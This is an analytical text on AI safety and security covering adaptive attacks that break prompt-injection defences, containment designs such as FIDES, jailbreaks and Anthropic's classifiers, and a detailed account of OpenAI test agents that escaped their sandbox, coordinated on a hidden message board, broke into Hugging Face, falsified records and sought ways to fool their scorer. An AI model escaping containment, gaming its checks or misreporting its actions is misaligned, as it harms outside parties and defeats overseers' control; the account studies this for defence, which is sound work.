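Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. This measures an average over past attacks, when what matters is the greatest loss a new attacker could cause. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. Its researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

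For each defence, they chose an automated attack that seemed likely to work and let it revise its attempts based on the results. They did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computation that would take. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time.

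| Kind of defence | How it is supposed to work | Results against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Attack success as low as 1% on known attacks, above 95% on adapted ones (two defences) |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 2% on known attacks, 96% on adapted ones (Meta SecAlign) |
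| Filtering | Uses a second model to screen what goes in or comes out | Above 90% on adapted attacks for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
| Hidden checks | Tests the model in a way the attacker is not supposed to know about | 76% on adapted attacks, and 95% when the attacker knew the design (MELON) |

In each test case, the attacker could try many times, often with feedback that a real outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. A rate of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would work. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so they warn against ranking the defences by these figures. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

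Researchers had faced a similar problem with image models about a decade earlier, when they found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make a model misclassify it. Others proposed defences, but Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke even those published at the leading conferences. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures did not help for long. Meaningful protection came from generating new attacks against the model throughout its training, and even that worked only for the kinds of alteration used. Programs that needed little computation were better than people at finding altered images that fooled a model, whereas people were still better at attacking language models in 2025.

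OpenAI has since applied the lesson about training to language models on a large scale. Wallace and colleagues trained a model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections while training other models to resist it. They rewarded GPT-Red for each valid attack and the defending models for resisting attacks while also completing the user's task, since a model that did nothing would be easy to protect. On scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had, and it reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

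OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it called its most robust model against prompt injection when it published the work in July 2026. This kind of training comes much closer to reducing the greatest loss than a fixed list does. But it replaces the worst input in *A* with the worst one GPT-Red can find, and someone else may find a worse one. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

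### Limiting what a misled model can do

Another approach is to accept that injected text will sometimes mislead a model and to design the system to limit the consequences. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels every piece of data an agent handles to record whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Ordinary program code, which injected text cannot mislead, checks the labels before the agent takes an action that matters.

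Suppose a user asks for a summary of three recent emails. One model, the planner, decides which tools to use, but FIDES hides the text of the emails from it and gives it only a name for each stored text. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the texts. FIDES stores the summary under another name, and the planner has it sent to the user without reading it. An instruction in an email could make the second model write a bad summary, but that model can't forward files or send money. If the planner needs to read untrusted text, FIDES blocks it from taking certain actions afterwards.

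Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. An undefended agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With FIDES and its checks switched on, it carried out none, after the researchers reviewed the results by hand and discarded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. They used a fixed type of attack, which would be weak evidence for a filter, but this matters less for FIDES because its protection comes from checking labels rather than recognising an attack's wording.

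The security measures reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent finished when nobody was attacking it. "Checks alone" means an ordinary agent with the same rules about actions but without FIDES's way of keeping untrusted text from the planner.

| Setting | Undefended | Checks alone | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
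| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES cut completed tasks from 84% to 50%. Some of the drop came from GPT-4o mishandling the stored names, and a better model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to schedule a payment, which is also what an attacker would want it to do. A better model can't complete those tasks unless someone relaxes the rules.

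One way to recover the lost tasks is to ask a person for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with label checks asked for approval only when an action failed a check. They completed as many tasks as an ordinary agent, and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels. But the approvals still take people's time. Costa and colleagues note that people tire of confirming too many actions, and a nurse on a busy night may approve whatever appears on the screen.

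Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, for these agents. The planner writes a complete plan before anything on the screen can influence it, with branches for possible events such as a cookie notice appearing. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts, but in practice someone would have to know which attempt had worked.

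This design prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to a website the attacker had chosen. Slightly altered images in advertisements also worked, even when a second model checked what the first had seen. The attacker can do less than in EchoLeak, where one email could redirect the assistant entirely, but a branch that leads to a payment page could still be expensive.

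A simpler rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. David C credits this rule to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, Copilot could have read a stranger's email or the company's confidential files, but not both while answering the same question. Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from some of Copilot's work, but users who choose them lose answers that depend on those emails.

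### Whether anyone can solve it

Few people who work on prompt injection expect a complete fix soon. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams that target people. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate it the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem.

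*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models of the current type can't be perfectly protected from prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between instructions and data. The proof has three parts. The model represents all text in the same way, so it can't reliably recover where a passage came from. Untrusted text enters the same computation that determines what the model does. And a developer can train on only finitely many examples, while there are infinitely many ways to phrase an instruction.

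The condition about enforcement leaves room for two kinds of progress. Designs such as FIDES enforce a separation outside the model, though they complete fewer tasks, as already described. Researchers could also build the separation into a new kind of model, for example one that can read a region of its input for information without letting that region change its goals. The paper compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which data overruns the space set aside for it in a computer's memory. Engineers spent decades adding partial defences against buffer overflows before programming languages that prevent them came into wide use.

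Developers are meanwhile paying people to keep looking for flaws. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the security company Gray Swan has repeated its injection competition several times, most recently in August. AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents like those customers use. These contests find flaws before criminals do, but they cannot prove that none are left.

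A company can still use a system that it can't make perfectly secure, just as banks employ staff who sometimes fall for scams, but it has to limit the damage one mistake can do. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. That risk is probably acceptable for a triage assistant that only suggests a rating to a nurse, but probably not for one that discharges patients on its own authority after reading notes that outsiders can influence.

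### Robustness in both fields

A system is robust if it keeps working when its input differs from what its developers expected. The input may differ by accident, as when a hospital adopts a new form or a scanner produces blurred pages, or deliberately, as when an attacker plants an instruction in it. Safety researchers and security researchers both call their subject robustness.

American research funding shows the split. Qi and colleagues point to a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that counts robustness as part of safety but excludes work on defending against adversaries. The defence research agency DARPA has funded that work through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme. A study of the same model's errors on the same kind of input could fall under either programme, depending on whether someone had caused the errors on purpose.

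Work on one kind of robustness often helps with the other, because a model that handles unusual inputs well is both less likely to fail by accident and harder to attack. But the two can also conflict. Lin and colleagues warn that aggressive training against attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. A hospital that bought the more attack-resistant of two assistants could end up putting more patients in the wrong place in the queue.

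A defence may still be useful after attackers have broken it, just as the checksum catches random errors but not deliberate forgery. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, which found that a defence against altered images still helped considerably with common kinds of image damage after attackers had learned to get around it. The attackers had shown only that some harmful inputs still worked, and the defence still protected against many others, including ones that occur by chance.

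Something like prompt injection can also happen by accident. Suppose a clinic sends a hospital a patient's notes with a covering line meant for the clinic's own staff: "Ignore the earlier assessment and treat as routine." The hospital's AI assistant may take the line as an instruction and lower the patient's rating. Nasr and colleagues broke labels around outside text more than 95% of the time, but similar labels could still prevent many of these accidents because no one is rewriting the clinic's line until it works.

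Filters also stop some real attackers, because many are careless or reuse messages they found online. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues call filters useful, though limited. Qi and colleagues worry that organisations preoccupied with determined adversaries will neglect cheap measures that would prevent accidents.

The hospital therefore needs anyone selling it a defence to say how often the assistant goes wrong on ordinary notes, and how often it goes wrong when skilled people have had time to work against that particular defence. If labels reduce mistakes on ordinary notes from 50 to 5 in 100,000, the hospital should use them, but it should not treat that figure as a reason to let the assistant act on a note without a nurse.

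## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In a prompt injection, a person writes the instruction that misleads the model. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, without anyone telling them to.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's live systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company had concluded that an AI system ran the whole operation, but it didn't know which model. It used an openly available model to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, after the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work. It also reported the incident to law enforcement.

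The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of its data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to files that the company's agents had stored online. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

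The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was running the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The agents got from the sandbox to the internet, and then into Hugging Face's servers, by using previously unknown software flaws and credentials that other people had left exposed online.

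On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, relying heavily on AI to analyse them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from their text. They said they had noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions.

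### Scale, damage and warnings

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

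According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. Hugging Face found no sign they had altered the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. It also said the agents had used four accounts on four other online services.

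Some of this behaviour had begun during training in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the shared server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. After reading the technical report, Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
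|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server, which had crashed under their traffic | Took the server offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
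| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Rebuilding the server in July also erased the message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI shut down most copies of the research model by 23 July, but found one still running on 29 July.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

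Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were after the solutions.

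OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer. Any of the agents could have passed by submitting the answer it already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't." But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined in.

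Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI told an agent to make a social media post show a particular time, using a program that couldn't set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this behaviour, but training rewarded it, as it had probably rewarded GPT-4o's flattery.

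### Opposite corners of the grid

Hugging Face and OpenAI would put this event in opposite corners of the grid, because each would start from its own system. An intruder got into Hugging Face's platform and copied private material, so Hugging Face would group the event with the theft of the hospital's weights. It was mostly a breach of confidentiality. The agents also breached integrity by changing one private code repository, but nobody released the change.

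From OpenAI's side, the system is its own models. Nobody had attacked them, and they harmed another company, so the event was a safety failure, like the hospital assistant that underrates heart attacks. When one company's AI can reach another company's computers, the same act can be a safety failure for the first company and a security failure for the second. The hospital example didn't show this because it involved only one system.

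OpenAI's research network was also harmed. The crash on 4 July was a loss of availability, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which started inside the network with credentials the company had issued. Under RAND's scale of weight security, developers at SL3 should be able to withstand disgruntled employees. An agent has no grievance, but it can have an employee's access and work overnight, so a developer's threat model has to include its own models. OpenAI said it was tightening access to model weights after the incident.

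### Whether the agents were attackers

Lin and colleagues define AI security as withstanding intentional attacks, which makes this event hard to classify. "No human directed the attack," according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written by a group of corporate security chiefs. If only people can have intentions, the break-in was an accident and therefore a safety failure. That label seems odd, because Hugging Face's staff responded with ordinary security work, shutting the intruder out, replacing the stolen credentials and calling in law enforcement.

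This was an attack if the agents had intentions, but whether they did is disputed. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not reflect any intent or knowledge of its own.

Karanikas's suggestion that intent should refer to the outcome does not help much either. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect. But a company that steals a rival's bid to win a contract may also not want to hurt the rival, and people would still call it an attacker.

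Attackers also adapt to defences, and it is easier to check whether the agents did this. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet in early July, the agents found another within days. They also found a way to make the record of their work show one command while the computer ran a different one. At least 96 of the records contained falsified entries, although the ones METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people.

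The choice of defence depends on whether the threat can adapt. A program with no intentions could have forged Bob's checksum as easily as Eve did, and Bob would have needed the same secret key to detect the forgery. Hugging Face likewise needed defences that would work against anything searching for a way around them.

Intent makes more difference after the attack. A criminal gang can come back, and its victim can't switch it off. OpenAI could switch off its agents and wanted to once it understood what they had done. A definition based on intent captures that difference, but it would have been little help to Hugging Face's staff on the weekend of the break-in, when they did not know who or what was attacking them.

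### From a security incident to misalignment

In July, OpenAI filed its announcement under "Security" and called the event an unprecedented cyber incident. By September, it believed that the cause was models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI had first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" because the agents had compromised another company's platform.

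Whether OpenAI classed an incident as security or misalignment affected whom it told. Companies have procedures for security incidents, which usually include warning the people affected. But OpenAI had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to a statement quoted by TechRadar, and reported it in research publications. When agents under test took over an obscure German wiki to use as another message board, OpenAI regarded this as one more example of misalignment, and the public learned of it weeks later from Reuters.

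OpenAI has since disclosed more cases. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company reviewed past training and testing, then began contacting dozens of outside parties. Some cases involved stolen access, and others were what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents posted material on other people's websites and left the owners to clean it up. Confidential data also leaked without any outsider trying to obtain it. Agents had sent some of OpenAI's training and evaluation data to outside services, and the company was removing user images from hosting sites.

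Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including examples that don't look like traditional security incidents. The cause inside the model matters little to the wiki's owner. A sensible rule would require a developer to notify anyone whose systems its agents had entered or altered, whichever department investigated.

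The technical report keeps the two subjects apart, with one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment.

| Chapter | Lesson | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Defenders should expect complex attacks that no person directs step by step. | The agents shared discoveries and combined separate weaknesses. |
| Security | Criminals and other attackers will use groups of agents deliberately. | This is a forecast, based on how much these agents achieved. |
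| Security | Every protection needs independent backups, and defenders should keep testing them with AI. | One shared server gave the agents both a meeting place and a way out. |
| Alignment | Models learn to cheat when cheating earns a reward. | Some forms of cheating increased during training. |
| Alignment | Persistence is useful but can make misbehaviour worse. | Agents turned to riskier methods the longer they were stuck. |
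| Alignment | Communication between agents can create risks. | Sharing data through unapproved channels also increased during training. |
| Alignment | The safeguards used in products would have caught this behaviour. | A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged many of them. |

The last alignment lesson could also appear in the security chapter, since a reviewing model restrains an agent from outside without changing its tendencies. OpenAI's staff encountered the same overlap between alignment and security during the incident. The people who found administrator control of the server on 5 July treated it as a break-in, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had seen an agent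 using it in May.

The security response was competent but incomplete. The models that had just taken over a server were left running, and two days later they were given the same unsolved tasks. An alignment researcher might have asked why the agents took over the server and what they would try next. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and is writing a joint procedure for responding to it.

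### What would have prevented it

Many security practitioners regard the incident as a failure of ordinary precautions. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues that no agent went "rogue", because ExploitGym asks systems to do this sort of thing, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. A post from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares the case to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. The security company Rapid7 focuses on the victim's side and advises giving data-processing servers as few permissions as possible and separating them, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot easily reach the rest.

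Precautions of this kind would probably have prevented the break-in. On 20 July OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from the shared server. If it had done so on 5 July, the agents would have lost their message board and their route to the internet. Prompt software updates would not have been enough, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. Rapid7's advice would have limited the damage at Hugging Face but would not have kept the agents out.

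This remedy works best in a laboratory. Agents that customers use to book travel or manage servers need access to other people's systems, so a developer can't simply disconnect them. The remedy also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents tried to get out. Rich Mogull, the Cloud Security Alliance's chief analyst, wrote in a post quoted in SmartBrief's *Escape from AI* that breaking into Hugging Face was the most effective path to the goal people had set.

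Safety researchers tend to start from that goal. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the event a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix the training. He later complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI still thought its problem was "mostly prosaic".

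A model that stopped and reported an impossible task would have had no reason to leave the sandbox, even if the sandbox was poorly secured. The agents that refused to take part show that even a model trained for persistence can behave this way. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and asking for help.

But nobody knows how to make this training reliable, as Mowshowitz himself says. Even if 99% of a developer's 20,000 agents refused to join an attack, 200 would take part, and any one of them could post a discovery for the others to use. Better training lowers the chance of an attempt, but a developer that had relied on it alone in July would have needed almost every agent to behave well.

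Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already made an argument that leads to a middle position. In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they wrote that a model's safety depends on the setting in which people use it, so most defences have to lie outside the model. They were mainly discussing misuse, but one of OpenAI's experiments after the incident fits their argument well. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym on the same model with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

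On this view, OpenAI could have prevented the incident by giving the agents clear limits and having a second model review their actions. It had left out these protections to learn what the models could do without them. It could have kept the limits on outside targets while letting the agents attack the software in the test. But even if those limits had cut the number of agents willing to attack outside targets a hundredfold, a few might have remained, and their task was to find weaknesses.

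OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor with this incident in mind, so the result gives little idea of how well it would catch a different one.

Nguyen and colleagues think this attention to the model is a mistake. In their view, investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved help OpenAI present the event as new and unforeseeable. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days from the first warning, on 26 May, to the day OpenAI found the last running copy. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state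 attorneys general are now investigating the event.

Other reporting supports their emphasis on management. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times summary of emails in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

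Stopping the test on 27 June, or leaving it off after 5 July, would have prevented this break-in and required no new technology. The company therefore can't easily avoid responsibility, whatever one believes about the models. But Nguyen and colleagues go too far if they mean that investigators can ignore how the models behave. The staff who let the test continue in June had already traced the alert to agents using a message board, but they needed some idea of what such agents might do next to see why that was a reason to stop.

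### The quarrel between the two communities

According to the Cloud Security Alliance post, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed escapes, including one in which a Meta model reached another company's systems because an outside testing firm had made a setup error. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

These cases have intensified an argument about who should be in charge. Booth (2026), in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, a report for TIME, describes two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Responses to the Hugging Face incident show how far apart the two communities can be. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the agents' "motives" in the worst ones. In Newport's view, the agents were doing what the test had designed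 them to do, which leaves little to investigate except the company's carelessness.

Security teams and safety researchers disagree partly because they are trying to prevent different things. A security team at Hugging Face has to keep out every intruder, including agents whose training it will never see, so a theory of their motives is of limited use. A safety researcher at OpenAI worries about the next model, which may encounter a barrier that nobody has tested against such a capable model. Hugging Face cannot retrain OpenAI's models, and better training at OpenAI will not protect Hugging Face from a criminal who uses someone else's model.

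Inside a developer, however, the two groups are guarding against the same agents, and someone needs the authority to stop a test. OpenAI now sends the most serious alerts to safety, security and research staff together, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was real, so if OpenAI had had this rule then and had ranked the alert as serious enough, the test would have stopped two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

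## Jailbreaks, misuse and the cost of safeguards

In misuse, a person deliberately uses a working AI system to harm someone. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not misuse in this sense, because nobody meant to harm Hugging Face.

Some misuse doesn't require getting past a safeguard. A fraudster could ask a chatbot for a polite letter reminding hospital patients to pay an overdue bill, then add his own account number. The chatbot would have no reason to refuse, because hospitals send such letters every day. For more clearly harmful requests, such as help with chemical weapons, developers train their models to refuse, and many also filter inputs and outputs. A user who attacks a model to get around that training uses a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

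Lin and colleagues classify by intent, so they count deliberate misuse, such as using a chatbot to produce disinformation or malicious code, as a security problem. They reserve safety for misuse that comes from the system's own flaws, as when someone relies on medical advice that the model got wrong. Khlaaf classifies by who gets hurt. By that test, the letter and the jailbreak are both safety problems, because the victims are outside the system.

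The fraudster's letter doesn't fit the first scheme well. Lin and colleagues formally define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the fraudster attacks none of these. Their definition of safety covers only unintended harm, but the fraudster intends harm. The letter is easy to classify with Khlaaf's test, but the test doesn't account for the fact that the fraudster will try again with different wording if the model refuses.

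A jailbreak is easier to divide between the two fields. The refusal is part of the system, so defeating it is a breach of integrity, which is a security problem. What the user then does with the answer harms people, which is a safety problem. Qi and colleagues use malicious use as their main example of a problem that needs both fields. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, but a determined person will try to get around the refusal, so it also needs protection from attack.

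Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company that released a model with no guardrails might be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user had defeated its guardrails, the user's act might break the causal link between the company and the harm. But when they wrote in 2024, there was no settled practice for resisting jailbreaks, so a court would have had little basis for judging whether the company's guardrails were adequate.

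### Useless answers and broken guarantees

People often demonstrate a jailbreak by getting a model to explain how to build a bomb. Critics reply that the instructions are naive and wouldn't work, so nobody is in more danger. Security researchers answer that the developer built a guardrail to stop the model from complying, so the guardrail failed when the model complied, whether or not the instructions work. Qi and colleagues, who describe this dispute, think it is useful to study the guardrail separately from the harm, because the harm a broken guardrail allows is likely to grow as models improve.

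The critics are right that a successful jailbreak is poor evidence of danger. It can even make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they reformatted the questions as two known jailbreaks require, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone without the training to spot the wrong answers would get little help from such a model and might injure themselves by following its instructions.

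Security researchers are right that a developer shouldn't wait until a jailbreak produces useful answers before testing the guardrail. Building a better guardrail takes time, and people can test one with questions whose answers are harmless, as Anthropic has done. Cunningham and colleagues also worry about the gap between 32.3% and 49%, because it suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities. But if every break simply counts as a failure, a forbidden limerick counts the same as working instructions for a nerve agent, and a developer has no way to decide which break to repair first.

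As models become more capable, the critics' argument covers fewer cases. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the American government used export controls in June 2026 to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable's guardrails on hacking. Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a software flaw into a working attack, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). If that refusal is a large part of what makes a model fit for release, a jailbreak removes much of the case for releasing it. A jailbroken model's answers would no longer be naive either, since models of this generation can break into real companies.

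### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published unusually full results for Constitutional Classifiers, one of its safeguards against jailbreaks. These classifiers are models that read a conversation and score how likely it is to be harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field.

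They concentrated on these because a novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't check them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process that has *N* steps. If a jailbreak gets a fully detailed answer for each step 60% of the time, the chance of getting one for every step is

0.6^*N*,

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. The real figure could be much higher, because the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. It also describes a novice. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer.

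To build the classifiers, Anthropic's staff first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then writes many questions and answers of each kind. Software translates and rewords them, and imitates the style of known attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless requests collected by contractors. If a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

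The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the answer while Claude was writing it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic's first prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The company then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though many contained some harmful information. One report seemed to succeed because of an error in the surrounding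 software, which kept showing text for a while after the classifier had flagged it.

A company could not sell a chatbot that refuses nearly half of its customers' requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers that use less computing power and have a longer list of permitted content. They tested them on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Claude blocked 14% of the attacks by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. Running the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

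### The public challenge

The 95% figure came from a fixed set of attacks. To test the classifiers against people who could adapt their attacks, Anthropic invited the public in February 2025 to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the guarded model. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

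The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real criminal would have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

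Willison objected at the time to the goal of finding a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The objection is fair. Anthropic's standard suits a novice who needs help with everything, but a chemist who is missing only one step could get enough help from some partial jailbreaks that the standard counts as successes for the defence.

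### The 2026 version

After the challenge, Anthropic found further weaknesses in the 2025 design, which judged questions and answers separately and so could miss an answer that looks harmless without its question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both together. This made attacks harder but increased the computation needed by half, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it to decide which conversations needed a closer look.

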